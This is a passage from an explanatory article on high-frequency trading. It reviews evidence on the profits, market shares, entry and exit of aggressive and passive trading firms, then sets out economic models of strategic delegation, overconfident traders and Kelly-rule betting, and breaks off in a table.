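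Slower firms could keep quoting because most trades are not races. A liquidity provider's realized spread is the half-spread it earns minus any price move against it afterwards, measured here over ten seconds. Outside races, the top six firms earned 0.35 basis points on this measure and slower firms earned 0.15. When sniped in races, the top six lost 1.70 basis points and slower firms lost 1.93.

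One reason is that fast firms often failed to react. When the top six firms had a quote at stake in a race, they tried to cancel it only 35 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that most quoting firms receive notice of the trade before they realize that the price is stale. The average loss is half a tick, which a firm can treat as a cost of doing business.

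Across all their quoting, the slower firms had a realized spread of −0.30 basis points and the top six had −0.09, a difference of about £22 for every £1 million traded. Both figures are close enough to zero that the time horizon matters. For FTSE 100 stocks as a whole, the average realized spread is slightly negative over ten seconds but slightly positive over one second or less. The top six also earned income from sniping, where they did about 80 percent of the taking.

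## What aggressive and passive high-frequency traders earn

The London data show that fast takers profit from slow quotes during races. Most trading happens outside races, so the data don't show whether taking liquidity pays better overall than providing it. The fullest evidence comes from the S&P 500 futures contract that Baron and colleagues studied, known as the E-mini. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, so one exchange's records cover every trade, and any dollar one trader gains, another loses. The exchange pays no rebates for posting offers in this contract and requires no one to quote.

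Of the 85 firms, the 18 labelled Aggressive mostly took liquidity, the 28 labelled Passive mostly provided it, and the other 39 were labelled Mixed.

### Revenue, return and risk

Baron and colleagues calculated a firm's daily revenue as cash from sales minus cash spent on purchases, plus the closing value of any contracts it still held. Turning revenue into a return requires knowing each firm's capital, which the data don't show, so they assumed that a firm had enough to pay in full for its largest position of the month, or about $10 million if it never held more than 200 contracts.

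A high return may only reflect a rising market. Alpha is the part of a return that remains after subtracting gains from general market movements. If a fund with half its money in a share index returns 12 percent while the index rises 10 percent, 5 points came from the index and the fund's alpha is 7 percent. Baron and colleagues also adjusted for three other patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The adjustments made little difference because high-frequency traders hold small positions for short periods. The average Aggressive firm had a return of 91.08 percent a year and an alpha of 90.67 percent.

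The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk: the average return, less the interest on a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, describes a firm that earns $45,000 on an average day with a standard deviation of $170,000. Its daily ratio is 0.265. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of 4.2, compared with about 0.3 for the S&P 500 index.

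| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alpha per year | 90.67% | 28.18% | 23.22% |
| Median alpha per year | 37.06% | 23.15% | 14.88% |
| Mean Sharpe ratio | 4.29 | 5.26 | 5.85 |
| Mean revenue per firm per day | $74,000 | $27,910 | $12,600 |
| Mean revenue per contract | $0.65 | $0.40 | $0.66 |

The average Aggressive firm earned almost six times as much per day as the average Passive firm, but took more risk for each dollar of return. A few very profitable firms pulled up the Aggressive average. Alphas varied so much among the 18 firms (the standard deviation was 175 percentage points) that their mean has a standard error of about 41 points. The 67-point gap between the Aggressive and Passive means is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors and could plausibly be due to chance. The gap in Sharpe ratios is about 1.2 standard errors, so it is no more certain. Aggressive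 firms are still ahead by a factor of 2.5 when compared by medians, which a few outliers can't move much.

Aggressive firms traded more than Passive firms but did not earn more per contract on average, when each firm counts equally. In August 2010, the average Aggressive firm traded about 35,000 contracts a day and the average Passive firm about 13,500. The biggest Aggressive firms seem to have earned more per contract than the smaller ones, since the Aggressive group as a whole made $0.85 per contract over the two years, against $0.46 for the Passive group.

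A lower Sharpe ratio would hurt a firm's chances of survival if a run of losses could bankrupt it. For the firm in the 2012 draft's example, starting with $10 million, the chance that losses ever use up the capital is e^(−2 × 45,000 × 10,000,000 / 170,000²), or about e^(−31), practically zero. This calculation overstates the safety of real firms because it leaves out running costs and assumes that daily results follow a bell curve. One Mixed firm lost $2.66 million in a single day in August 2010. Still, ordinary bad days were unlikely to bankrupt an average Aggressive firm.

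Aggressive firms, unlike Passive ones, earned more when prices were volatile. In August 2011, the Aggressive firms together averaged $2.7 million a day, and that month accounted for about a quarter of their earnings over the 17 months of data. In January 2012, they lost $86,000 a day while the Passive firms made $403,000 a day, which reversed the ranking for the full period.

### Who lost to whom

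Baron and colleagues also measured how much each type of trader made or lost against the others in August 2010, based on which side of each trade was ahead one minute later. In the table, "Everyone else" covers pension funds, hedge funds, small traders and slower market makers. Figures are in millions of dollars for the month, and negative numbers are losses.

| Gains of | From Aggressive | From Mixed | From Passive | From everyone else | Total |
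|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | – | 7.19 | 2.56 | 12.21 | 21.95 |
| Mixed | −7.19 | – | 1.40 | 18.56 | 12.77 |
| Passive | −2.56 | −1.40 | – | 4.46 | 0.50 |

About 45 percent of the Aggressive firms' gains came from other high-frequency traders. Passive firms gained $4.46 million from everyone else and lost 89 percent of it to Aggressive and Mixed firms. These gains are measured after one minute and differ from final earnings. The Aggressive firms' actual revenue that month was $11.1 million, about half their one-minute total in the table, while the Passive firms' revenue was $1.0 million, about double their one-minute total.

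Baron and colleagues found no downward trend in the revenue of Aggressive firms over two years, after adjusting for volatility and for trading by everyone else. A decline would be expected if these firms were driving out their rivals, because so much of their gain came from those rivals.

The timing of Aggressive firms' gains suggests that sniping was only part of their business. In August 2010, the median Aggressive firm made its money on price movements lasting 1,000 to 100,000 transactions and lost money on most shorter ones. At the E-mini's rate of about ten transactions a second, that range runs from under two minutes to almost three hours. A sniper gains almost at once, so this looks more like forecasting. The median Passive firm earned the spread within two minutes and lost money on longer movements. The largest Aggressive firms may have differed from the median one, since the group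 as a whole was already well ahead after a minute.

### Shares of trading volume

Between August 2010 and August 2012, the Aggressive firms' share of E-mini volume grew by half:

| Share of volume | August 2010 | August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 15.22% | 22.63% |
| Mixed | 30.28% | 24.59% |
| Passive | 8.87% | about 8.3% |
| Everyone else | 45.63% | 44.47% |

The last Passive figure is the total for all high-frequency traders minus the other two types. The ratio of Aggressive to Passive volume rose from 1.72 to 2.72 in two years, so its logarithm rose by 0.46, or about 0.23 a year. In the selection equation, this is the rate at which Aggressive firms gained on Passive ones. If two types started with equal volume and this rate held, the losing type would still have a tenth of their combined volume after nine and a half years.

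Mixed firms accounted for most of the loss. Aggressive firms gained on them at a rate of about 0.30 a year, and Passive firms at about 0.07. A reward for taking liquidity doesn't by itself explain this order, because Mixed firms would then be expected to finish between the other two types. Profit doesn't explain it either, because the average Mixed firm earned more than twice as much per day as the average Passive firm.

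The rate of 0.23 is a rough estimate because it compares just two months, and the Aggressive share ranged from 9.5 to 17.6 percent on different days within the first. If the Passive share at the end was a percentage point higher or lower than the subtraction suggests, the rate would be 0.17 or 0.30. There is some doubt about that share because the shares imply that Passive volume fell by almost a third, whereas Baron and colleagues describe it as relatively constant.

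The cause of the change is also uncertain. The 2012 draft reports that no Mixed or Passive firm became Aggressive during the two years, which is evidence against individual accounts adapting, at least enough to change their category. But the study counts each account as a firm, so if an owner closed a Mixed account and moved the money into an Aggressive one, the data would show one firm shrinking and another growing.

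The Aggressive firms grew slowly despite their high returns. Their trading volume rose by only about 8 percent over the two years, and they gained market share mainly because the whole market shrank by 27 percent. A firm that earned the median Aggressive alpha of 37 percent a year and reinvested everything would almost double its capital in that time. Either the owners took most of the profit out, or there were not enough good trades to absorb it. Models in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, such as Blume and Easley's, would therefore have overestimated how fast these firms expanded.

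### Entry, exit and concentration

Aggressive trading was risky for new firms. From 2011 on, established Aggressive firms returned 0.665 percent a day on their assumed capital. New ones returned about 0.75 percentage points a day less in their first month, so they lost money. On each day of that month, a new Aggressive firm was also 1.86 percentage points more likely than an older one to stop trading for good. Over 21 trading days, that extra risk alone would remove about a third of the newcomers, since 0.9814²¹ is about 0.67.

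New Passive firms, by contrast, earned returns in their first month close to those of established Passive firms. Their extra risk of exit was 0.17 percentage points a day, too small to distinguish from zero. A newcomer who chose a strategy by the average Aggressive return would have been relying mostly on the results of firms that had already survived.

The finding on exit is better supported than the finding on returns. In the 2012 draft, which used a different measure of profit and more control variables, new Aggressive firms also had a higher risk of exit, but their first-month profits were not clearly lower. A shortfall appeared only when firms were counted as new for three or four months. Both versions probably rely on a few new firms, because there were 14 Aggressive firms in August 2010 and only 18 in the whole sample. According to the draft, older firms may also have done better because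 the weak ones had already left, not because experience helped them.

Selection by profit is clearer within each type of firm than between types. Baron and colleagues ranked the firms of each type by their August 2010 profit. Every Aggressive and Mixed firm in the bottom third had left the market by January 2012, and every Passive firm in the bottom third had left by April 2012.

The Passive type also became much more concentrated. Baron and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's share of its type's volume. Ten equal firms score 0.1 and a single firm scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would have the same score.

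| Herfindahl index of volume | 2010 | Second half of 2012 | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.200 | 0.199 | 5.0, then 5.0 |
| Mixed | 0.239 | 0.248 | 4.2, then 4.0 |
| Passive | 0.129 | 0.331 | 7.8, then 3.0 |

The same index for revenue rose from 0.287 to 0.545 among Passive firms, equivalent to going from three and a half firms with equal revenue to fewer than two. It barely changed among Aggressive firms. Almost the whole rise in the Passive volume index had happened by the first half of 2011, when it reached 0.329. Such a sudden change could come from one or two firms growing quickly rather than from a steady squeeze on market makers. In either case, liquidity provision kept most of its share of the market, but a few firms came to do most of it.

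### Costs and capital that the study could not see

All the revenue figures are gross, before the exchange's fee of $0.15 per contract and the cost of salaries, computers and data. The fee alone would cut the median Passive firm's revenue from $0.41 to $0.26 a contract and the median Aggressive firm's from $0.65 to $0.50. The average Aggressive firm took in $18.6 million a year from the E-mini and the average Passive firm $3.2 million. Differences in speed partly explain which firms earned more, according to the 2019 journal version of the study by Baron and colleagues, but speed is expensive. If Aggressive firms spent $10 million a year more on it than Passive firms, the amount one options market maker said it spent on limiting its losses to faster traders, about two-thirds of the $15.4 million gap would disappear.

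The returns are too low for every type of trader because the calculation assumes too much capital. Traders in the E-mini had to deposit only about a tenth of a contract's value, so actual returns on capital may have been several times higher. This error affects comparisons between types less, unless one type kept more spare cash than another. A firm's largest position may be a poor measure of its spare cash.

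The study also covers only the E-mini contract, so its records leave out what firms made or lost elsewhere. A Passive firm that lost money on the E-mini might have made more than that on a related fund in New York, and an Aggressive firm's gains might have been offset by losses in other markets.

### Other markets

British shares give a different ranking. Benos and Sagade, in *Price discovery and the cross-section of high-frequency trading*, examined the ten largest high-frequency firms in 92 FTSE 100 stocks from September to December 2012. They called a firm passive if it typically took liquidity in no more than a third of its volume and aggressive if it took more than two-thirds. The table shows averages for one firm in one stock on one day, across four exchanges and before fees and rebates:

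| | Passive | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean revenue | £2,382 | £188 | £59 |
| Median revenue | £41 | £9 | £39 |
| Mean share of the stock's volume | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The passive firms' high average is not very reliable. One result in twenty was a loss of £16,358 or worse, and one in twenty was a gain of £26,426 or better. The medians of the passive and aggressive firms are almost equal. The figures show no earnings advantage for aggressive firms, even though they had the largest share of volume.

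Benos and Sagade also found a possible limit on the growth of aggressive firms. To gauge how well informed each group's liquidity-taking trades were, they estimated how much those trades contributed to lasting price changes. Aggressive firms accounted for 11.8 percent of all liquidity-taking volume but only 9.6 percent of the information in trades, an information-to-volume ratio of 0.81. For passive firms, which rarely took liquidity, the ratio was 4.96. Benos and Sagade infer that aggressive firms' strategies don't scale up well, because a firm that acts on more signals has to include weaker ones. Competition among firms could have the same effect. If the E-mini was similar, this would help explain why highly profitable Aggressive firms there grew so little.

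Hagströmer and Nordén (2013), in *The diversity of high-frequency traders*, found that market makers did 63 to 72 percent of high-frequency trading volume on Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange. Passive firms did only 16 percent of high-frequency volume in the E-mini in August 2010. The two studies sort firms differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The Stockholm market makers also had lower latency than the other high-frequency traders and used it partly to revise their quotes, so faster traders are not always more aggressive.

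Few studies use newer data on profits by type. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Intraday Forecasting Ability and Liquidity Provision of Institutional Traders*, used records of five stocks over five days in November 2010. They paired each purchase with a later sale of the same shares by the same institution, or the reverse, and compared the profits. Pairs earned about 1.3 units of an unnamed currency more when one trade came from a standing offer than when neither did, and about 5.1 units more when both did.

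This comparison holds the trader constant, so it doesn't just reflect differences in skill between firms. But it includes only completed trades. A trader who posts an offer and waits may miss the trade when the price moves away, and the data omit the missed profit. The sample also covers many kinds of institutions, not only high-frequency traders.

A firm may use both aggressive and passive orders, depending on conditions. Goldstein and Hagströmer (2014), in *How Aggressive Are High-Frequency Traders?*, found that high-frequency traders supply liquidity when the spread is wide and order more aggressively when a new passive order would join a long queue on their own side of the book. The share of trades in which a firm takes liquidity therefore partly reflects the markets it trades in.

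Exchange rebates also affect what high-frequency traders earn. Hao and colleagues cite research on US shares which found that these traders' standing offers lost money on average before rebates, but made money in large stocks after rebates. Passive firms in the E-mini received no rebates, which may be one reason they earned so much less there than Aggressive firms.

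## How entrants take share, and what became of slower firms

Aggressive firms gained share in the E-mini over two years, but market-wide totals don't show who took volume from whom. This is easier to see when a new firm enters, because researchers can compare its rivals' volume just before and just after it starts trading.

### Entrants on the Alpha exchange

Alpha, a Canadian stock exchange, opened in November 2008 and had over 20 percent of the country's trading volume by January 2010. Its records identify each trader by an anonymous code, so they show the day a firm first traded each stock. In *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets (2014) used these records to study 240 entries by 17 high-frequency traders, counting one entry each time a firm started trading a stock.

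For each entry, they compared the ten trading days before with the ten after. Volumes also change for unrelated reasons, so they made the same comparison in 30 similar stocks that no HFT entered at the time, and subtracted the change there. If the HFTs' share rose by 4 percentage points in the entered stock and by 1 point in the others, the estimated effect would be 3 points.

Entrants accounted for about 15 percent of volume in their first ten days. Incumbent HFTs lost 2.94 points of share on average, while all HFTs together, including the entrant, gained 2.63. Those two changes imply that the average entrant gained 5.57 points, just over half of it from other HFTs. (The gain is well below 15 percent mainly because the study counts the buyer and the seller of each share separately when it measures changes.)

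| Order of entry into the stock | HFTs' share before | Change, all HFTs (points) | Change, incumbent HFTs (points) | Part of entrant's gain that came from incumbents | Entrant's order aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.4% | +6.2 | −2.4 | 28% | 38% |
| Second | 34.1% | +2.0 | −3.3 | 63% | 66% |
| Third | 41.5% | +1.3 | −3.2 | 70% | 50% |
| Fourth | 48.5% | +1.1 | −3.5 | 77% | 52% |
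| Fifth | 47.3% | +1.0 | −1.7 | 62% | 82% |
| Sixth or later | 47.8% | −0.3 | −3.4 | all | 88% |

The study leaves out some earlier arrivals, such as HFTs that came in 2008, so even its "first" entrants often had HFT rivals. From the third entrant on, the rise in HFTs' total share was too small to distinguish from zero, and entrants took most of their volume from rival HFTs. Brogaard and colleagues infer that HFTs want to trade with only part of the order flow, between 40 and 50 percent on Alpha.

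A loss of 2.94 points from a starting share of 36 percent lowers the log of the ratio of the incumbents' share to everyone else's by 0.13. A change of that size would take about seven months at the rate Passive firms lost share to Aggressive ones in the E-mini. On Alpha it took two weeks, but it was a single step that followed a new arrival, and a 20-day window can't show whether the incumbents then lost more share or regained some.

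These figures also exclude 43 entries in which the newcomer averaged less than 2 percent of the stock's volume, so a typical attempt at entry probably took less from incumbents than the table shows.

### How the incumbents responded

Within days, incumbents changed how they traded. After a passive firm entered, the tightest spread quoted by any incumbent HFT narrowed by 0.76 basis points, from an average of 4.5. Entrants quoted an average spread of 5.64 basis points, so they seem to have won volume without regularly beating the best incumbent on price. The comparison is a little unfair to entrants because it sets one firm's quotes against the best of several.

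Aggressive entrants made the incumbents' trades less predictive. Before such an entry, the price moved 0.9 cents in the best-informed incumbent's favour in the five seconds after it traded $10,000 of a stock. After the entry, it moved 0.3 cents less. The earliest aggressive entrants predicted prices better than any incumbent, so incumbents may have lost trades to them because of their better forecasts. But incumbents still lost about 3 points of share when the sixth and later aggressive entrants arrived, even though those firms were half as well informed as the best incumbent (0.4 cents against 0.8).

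Later entrants took liquidity in 88 percent of their trades, compared with 38 percent for first entrants, possibly because there was less left to earn from quoting. The incumbents' tightest spread averaged 7.25 basis points before the first passive entry into a stock and 2.06 before the sixth and later passive entries. The trend describes which firms entered and what strategies they used, so it doesn't show that passive firms were disappearing.

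The revenue results are weak. Incumbents' revenue fell by an estimated $27 per $10,000 traded, but the estimate is too noisy to rule out no change. The $36 fall for all HFTs is just statistically significant, but none of the estimates by order of entry is. The level of revenue is also hard to believe. Incumbents supposedly earned $34 per $10,000 (34 basis points) before an entry, when their best spreads were under 5 basis points. The market maker that Menkveld studied in Dutch shares earned well under €1 per €10,000.

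Brogaard and colleagues did not compare the firms' latency or capital, or break down the incumbents' lost volume by type of firm. Their study therefore doesn't show whether the incumbents that shrank were slower, poorer or less aggressive than the entrants.

### What the published version changed

In the journal version published five years later, *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (2019), Brogaard and Garriott reached a different conclusion about whom the later entrants displaced. They used a stricter definition that left 11 HFTs, but extended the study to 279 stocks and 1,121 entries and followed each entry for three months. They dropped the 2 percent minimum, and the median entrant had only 2.6 percent of volume in its first month.

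In this version, the second HFT to enter a stock took 5.1 points of share from the incumbent in the first month, and the incumbent's loss was 6 points in the third. Fourth and later entrants took 0.4 points from incumbents in the first month, and by the second month that loss was indistinguishable from zero. These late entrants also raised the HFTs' total share by 2.4 points in the first month and 2.8 in the third. About 85 percent of their first-month gain therefore came from traders who were not HFTs, whereas in the 2014 version most or all of it came from rival HFTs.

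The smaller entrants may explain part of the reversal, since a firm with a small share of the volume can grow without its rivals noticing much. The published version covers nearly five times as many entries and a longer period, so it deserves more weight on this point. However, it also has a filter, counting only firms that kept trading the stock for three months.

Brogaard and Garriott explain their results by quantity competition, in which each firm decides how much to supply and prices fall gradually as firms arrive. Under price competition, two equally efficient firms would push the price down to cost, and a third would change nothing. Incumbents' spreads fell by 37 basis points after a second passive HFT arrived and by another 3 after a third, which fits quantity competition.

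The volumes fit the textbook model of quantity competition less well. In that model, N identical firms together supply N/(N + 1) of what a perfectly competitive market would. A fourth firm raises the total from 3/4 to 4/5 and supplies 1/5 itself, so the three incumbents' output falls from 3/4 to 3/5. Three-quarters of the entrant's volume should therefore come from the incumbents. The 2014 estimate for fourth entrants was 77 percent, but the published estimate, for fourth and later entrants, is about 15 percent. Either the late entrants differed a lot from the incumbents or they found customers the incumbents were not serving.

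### Entry in Sweden and the Netherlands

Breckenfelder (2019) objects in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality* that Alpha handled only 7 to 18 percent of trading in Canadian stocks and that its records don't name the HFTs. A firm that lost volume on Alpha might have gained it in Toronto. Breckenfelder used Stockholm data from June 2009 to January 2010, when nearly all trading in the 30 largest Swedish stocks took place on one exchange and the records named each HFT.

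Breckenfelder compares days when one HFT traded a stock with days when two or more did, in 228 short windows around a change between the two. When HFTs had a rival, the speculative share of their volume rose from 29 to 41 percent, and bid-ask spreads widened by about 5 percent. Both changes reversed when the rival left. Breckenfelder counts a purchase as speculative if the price had risen over the previous five minutes and fell back over the next five, and treats sales the same way.

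The estimate barely changes when Breckenfelder allows for lasting differences between firms, so it doesn't merely reflect the arrival of more speculative ones. The same firm traded differently depending on whether it had competition that day. This adaptation happened far faster than selection could change market shares. An earlier version of the study, *Competition between high-frequency traders, and market quality*, found that HFTs also took more liquidity when they competed.

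The measure of speculation doesn't single out profitable sniping, because it also includes purchases made at a bad price, after a rise that soon reverses. Breckenfelder's other measures, which record whether HFTs traded in the direction the price was moving, also more than doubled.

Firms may also choose to enter a stock just when it becomes attractive to speculate in. To address this, Breckenfelder used a European reform of October 2009 that reduced tick sizes for some stocks. In one group of affected stocks, no new HFTs entered and speculation did not increase, even though the HFTs' share of trading roughly doubled, from 8 to 16 percent. In another group, new HFTs entered and the speculative share rose by about 4 percentage points. The effect of competition is still present in this test, but at a third of its original size.

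In Menkveld's study of Dutch stocks, a mostly passive firm took a large share of trading. Chi-X, a new exchange, opened in April 2007 and had 1 to 2 percent of trades in Dutch stocks for its first few months. Its share jumped above 10 percent in August, when one high-frequency trader began trading both there and on Euronext, the established exchange. Menkveld reports in the published version that this firm took part in 64.4 percent of trades on Chi-X and 8.1 percent on Euronext. Bid-ask spreads fell by about half relative to Belgian stocks that Chi-X did not yet offer.

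The entrant was fast, replacing its quotes in at most 1.67 milliseconds on average, but it didn't need much money. Menkveld estimates that, for the average stock, it never had to deposit more than about €2 million with the clearing houses, which guarantee trades. Chi-X's fees also favoured posting quotes, as the entrant did, because the exchange paid 0.2 basis points to the owner of a standing offer and charged the taker 0.3. Other traders seem to have adapted to the new spreads. On 24 and 31 December 2007, the entrant was almost absent and Chi-X's share fell close to zero, but spreads stayed narrow. The data end in June 2008, too early to show what happened to the entrant once similar rivals arrived.

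### The industry since 2009

HFTs' share of US stock trading peaked above 60 percent in 2009 and was about 50 percent in 2017, according to figures from the research firm TABB Group cited in *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?* (Breckenfelder, 2020). The same paper reports estimates from Europe's securities regulator that range from 24 to 43 percent of volume there. HFTs' income fell much further than their share of trading. The brokerage Rosenblatt Securities estimated that they made about $5 billion from US stocks in 2009 and about $1 billion in 2012. Markets had become calmer and trading volume had dropped, which hurt fast and slow firms alike. The fall in income is therefore weak evidence of selection, although it left less money to cover the fixed cost of speed.

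Getco, a Chicago market maker, was one of the leading firms before the decline and was not known for being slow. It described itself as among the top five traders by volume on many exchanges, and Menkveld notes that it had invested in Chi-X and in BATS, a similar new exchange in the United States. Its profits fell steeply in 2012, and in 2013 it merged with Knight Capital, a larger broker and market maker. Virtu, a high-frequency firm, bought the merged company, KCG, in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. Getco's algorithms may have stayed in use after these deals, since a buyer can keep running the code it acquires.

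On 1 August 2012, Knight's software was supposed to send orders to the market until it had filled each customer's request. A piece of old code no longer counted the shares already traded, so the software kept sending orders, and Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Investors, including Getco, had to rescue the company with new capital, and it later lost its independence. The losses came from a missing limit, which is the opposite of what one would expect if competition mainly punished restraint.

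Lack of speed better explains the decline of Spread Networks, whose New York–Chicago fibre-optic cable was slower than the microwave links that followed. The telecommunications company Zayo bought the business in 2018 for $127 million, less than half the cable's estimated cost. Spread Networks sold connections and did not trade, but its customers had to pay for the faster link or lose races.

The number of market makers in US options has fallen. Rosenbaum cites evidence from IEX that the remaining firms display less liquidity for each option and that their spreads almost doubled over the past decade. IEX, an exchange that delays incoming orders to protect quotes from sniping, had an interest in the argument because it was seeking approval for an options exchange with such a delay. If competition had mainly removed firms that were unwilling to cut their prices, spreads should have narrowed.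 Wider spreads fit better with sniping and the cost of speed driving firms out, as Volant Trading said had happened to it, and the survivors charging more.

Citadel Securities says on its website that it handles 30 percent of options volume, which is the clearest sign of concentration in 2026. US exchanges list around 1.5 million different options, compared with about 11,000 stocks. Continuously pricing a large part of them takes computing power and capital that a small firm would struggle to afford, so scale could produce this concentration even if every firm's algorithms had the same aim. Speed matters too, though XTX Markets has grown large by relying more on forecasts. Whether Citadel Securities' algorithms stop at some target can't be inferred from its 30 percent share.

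## When a market rewards a more aggressive aim

Economists have studied when an aggressive aim helps a firm that is no faster or better informed than its rivals. The answer depends mostly on how rivals respond and what the firm needs to survive.

### Hiring someone who wants more than profit

An owner can sometimes earn more by handing decisions to someone with a different aim, which economists call strategic delegation. In 1985 the economist John Vickers gave the example of a monopolist facing a possible competitor. If the competitor enters, a manager who cares only about profit will share the market, because a price war would cost more. A manager who also wants to dominate the market might start a price war anyway. A competitor who knows this stays out, and the monopolist keeps its whole profit.

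Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to firms that already share a market. In one of their two models, firms compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition). Suppose two firms sell quantities q₁ and q₂ at a margin (price minus cost per unit) of 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁ × (1 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximize profit, each sells 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

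Suppose firm 1's owner publicly promises the manager a bonus of b for each unit sold, at negligible cost to the firm. The manager maximizes profit plus b × q₁, so he or she sells (1 + b − q₂)/2. Firm 2 expects this and sells less. If firm 2 offers no bonus, the best bonus for firm 1's owner is 1/4. If both owners offer bonuses, each does best with 1/5.

| Bonuses | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Margin | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
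|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Firm 1 only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The firms face another prisoner's dilemma. Both earn less with the bonuses than they would if neither had one, but neither can gain by giving up its bonus while the other keeps one. If firm 1 did so, its profit would fall from 0.08 to 0.071.

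Firm 1 gains from its bonus only because firm 2 sells less in response. If firm 2 didn't know about a bonus of 1/4 and went on selling 1/3, firm 1 would sell 0.458, the margin would drop to 0.208 and firm 1 would earn 0.095, less than with no bonus. Trading firms keep their code secret, so a rival would have to infer an algorithm's aim from its orders. Within days of a new firm's arrival, incumbents on Alpha changed how they traded, but that shows a response to the entrant's trading, not necessarily to its aim.

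Fershtman and Judd also found that owners distort their managers' aims less when they are uncertain about future costs, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

### Competing on price reverses the result

Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical goods, choose prices, and have no costs. Firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2 units when it charges p₁ and its rival charges p₂. If both maximize profit, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444.

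If firm 1 commits to a lower price of 0.6, its rival cuts to 0.65 and firm 1 earns only 0.435. Firm 1 does better by committing to a higher price. Its best choice is 0.714, which leads the rival to raise its own price to 0.679, and firm 1 then earns 0.446. An owner can commit to a higher price by penalizing the manager slightly for each unit sold. If both owners do this, each firm charges 0.727 and earns 0.463, which is more than each would earn if both sought only profit. In Fershtman and Judd's version, managers likewise receive less for an extra sale than the profit it brings the firm.

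Whether a market rewards a more aggressive aim depends on how rivals respond. When firms compete on quantity, a firm that expects its rival to sell more will sell less, but when they compete on price, a firm that expects its rival to cut prices will cut its own. It isn't obvious which case fits high-frequency trading. Brogaard and Garriott explained the spreads on Alpha by quantity competition, which would favour aggressive aims, but the volumes fitted that model poorly. Market makers post prices, but for identical shares, and the price model covers only differentiated goods.

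*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) models users who each tell a learning program what they want and let it play a game for them. It also reports a companion paper's findings that users can gain by giving their own program a false value for the item in repeated second-price auctions, but prefer to give the true value in repeated first-price auctions. This reverses the usual advice for people who bid for themselves, so the best aim to give a program depends on what the other programs learn to do.

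### Overconfident traders

Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, applied the commitment argument to financial markets. Two funds have private information about a security. Their buying pushes up the price, so each wants to buy less if it expects the other to buy more. An overconfident fund manager, who overestimates how accurate the information is, buys more than a rational one would, and a rational rival responds by buying less. If the security is worth 1 more than its current price, and each unit bought raises the price by 1, the profits are the same as in the quantity example.

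An overconfident manager can earn more than a rational rival, and more than a rational manager would have earned in the same job. For some parameter values, Kyle and Wang found a prisoner's dilemma in which both funds hire overconfident managers. In 1998, Alexandros Benos (not the Benos who studied British shares) extended the argument to traders whose information only partly overlaps.

An overconfident manager wants ordinary profit but misjudges the evidence. This manager may place the same orders as one with a more aggressive aim, such as volume for its own sake, so selection that acts on orders could favour either one.

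Hirshleifer and Luo (2000), in *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market*, point out that both models need informed traders who are large enough to move prices, and rivals who recognize the overconfidence. Without that recognition, trading more aggressively lowers expected profit. Their own model drops both requirements. It has many small, risk-averse traders, some rational and some overconfident. It also has noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the security's value, such as a need for cash, and whose orders push its price away from that value.

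Rational traders bet against these price errors but limit their positions because of the risk. Overconfident traders underestimate the risk, take bigger positions and earn more on average. If there are too many of them, their own trades push the price too far, and rational traders profit by taking the other side. Types that earn more become more common, until the overconfident share settles at

a² × X × V × C / (E − C)

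where a is aversion to risk, X is the variance of noise trading, V is the variance of the security's value, E is the true variance of the error in the traders' information, and C is the smaller variance that overconfident traders believe in. If the formula gives 1 or more, rational traders disappear.

When a = 1, V = 1, E = 2, C = 1 and X = 0.5, half of the informed traders are overconfident in the long run. Halving the level of noise trading reduces their share to a quarter, and doubling it drives out every rational trader. With no noise trading, overconfident traders disappear. If overconfidence is more extreme, with C = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the overconfident share is only 17 percent.

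In the model, types spread according to expected profit, so the extra risk a trader takes never counts against them. Hirshleifer and Luo defend this by arguing that people who copy others can see profit more easily than risk. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, are sceptical of models in which successful types spread by a standard formula for imitation, because those models rest on unlikely assumptions about what traders can observe. *On the survival of earnings fixated traders in an informational environment* describes a competitive market in which underestimating risk gives no such advantage. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) also uses an imitation-style model and finds that the survival of less rational traders depends on how the types affect each other's payoffs and on differences in their trading frictions.

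The argument may not fit high-frequency traders well. The overconfident share depends on the square of risk aversion, and a firm with a Sharpe ratio above 4 has little reason to be risk-averse.

### Selection by growth of wealth

A trader who risks its own capital can have the highest average profit and still go broke. Suppose a bet pays even odds and wins 60 percent of the time. Staking a fraction f of one's wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the expected growth of its logarithm is

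0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per round. This is highest at f = 0.2. The rule of choosing the stake with the highest expected log growth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

| Stake | Growth of average wealth per round | Typical growth per round | What $1 typically becomes after 500 rounds | Rounds to fall from half to a tenth of combined wealth, against a 20% staker |
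|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | $1 | 109 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $1,850 | 431 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $23,600 | – |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $0.29 | 97 |

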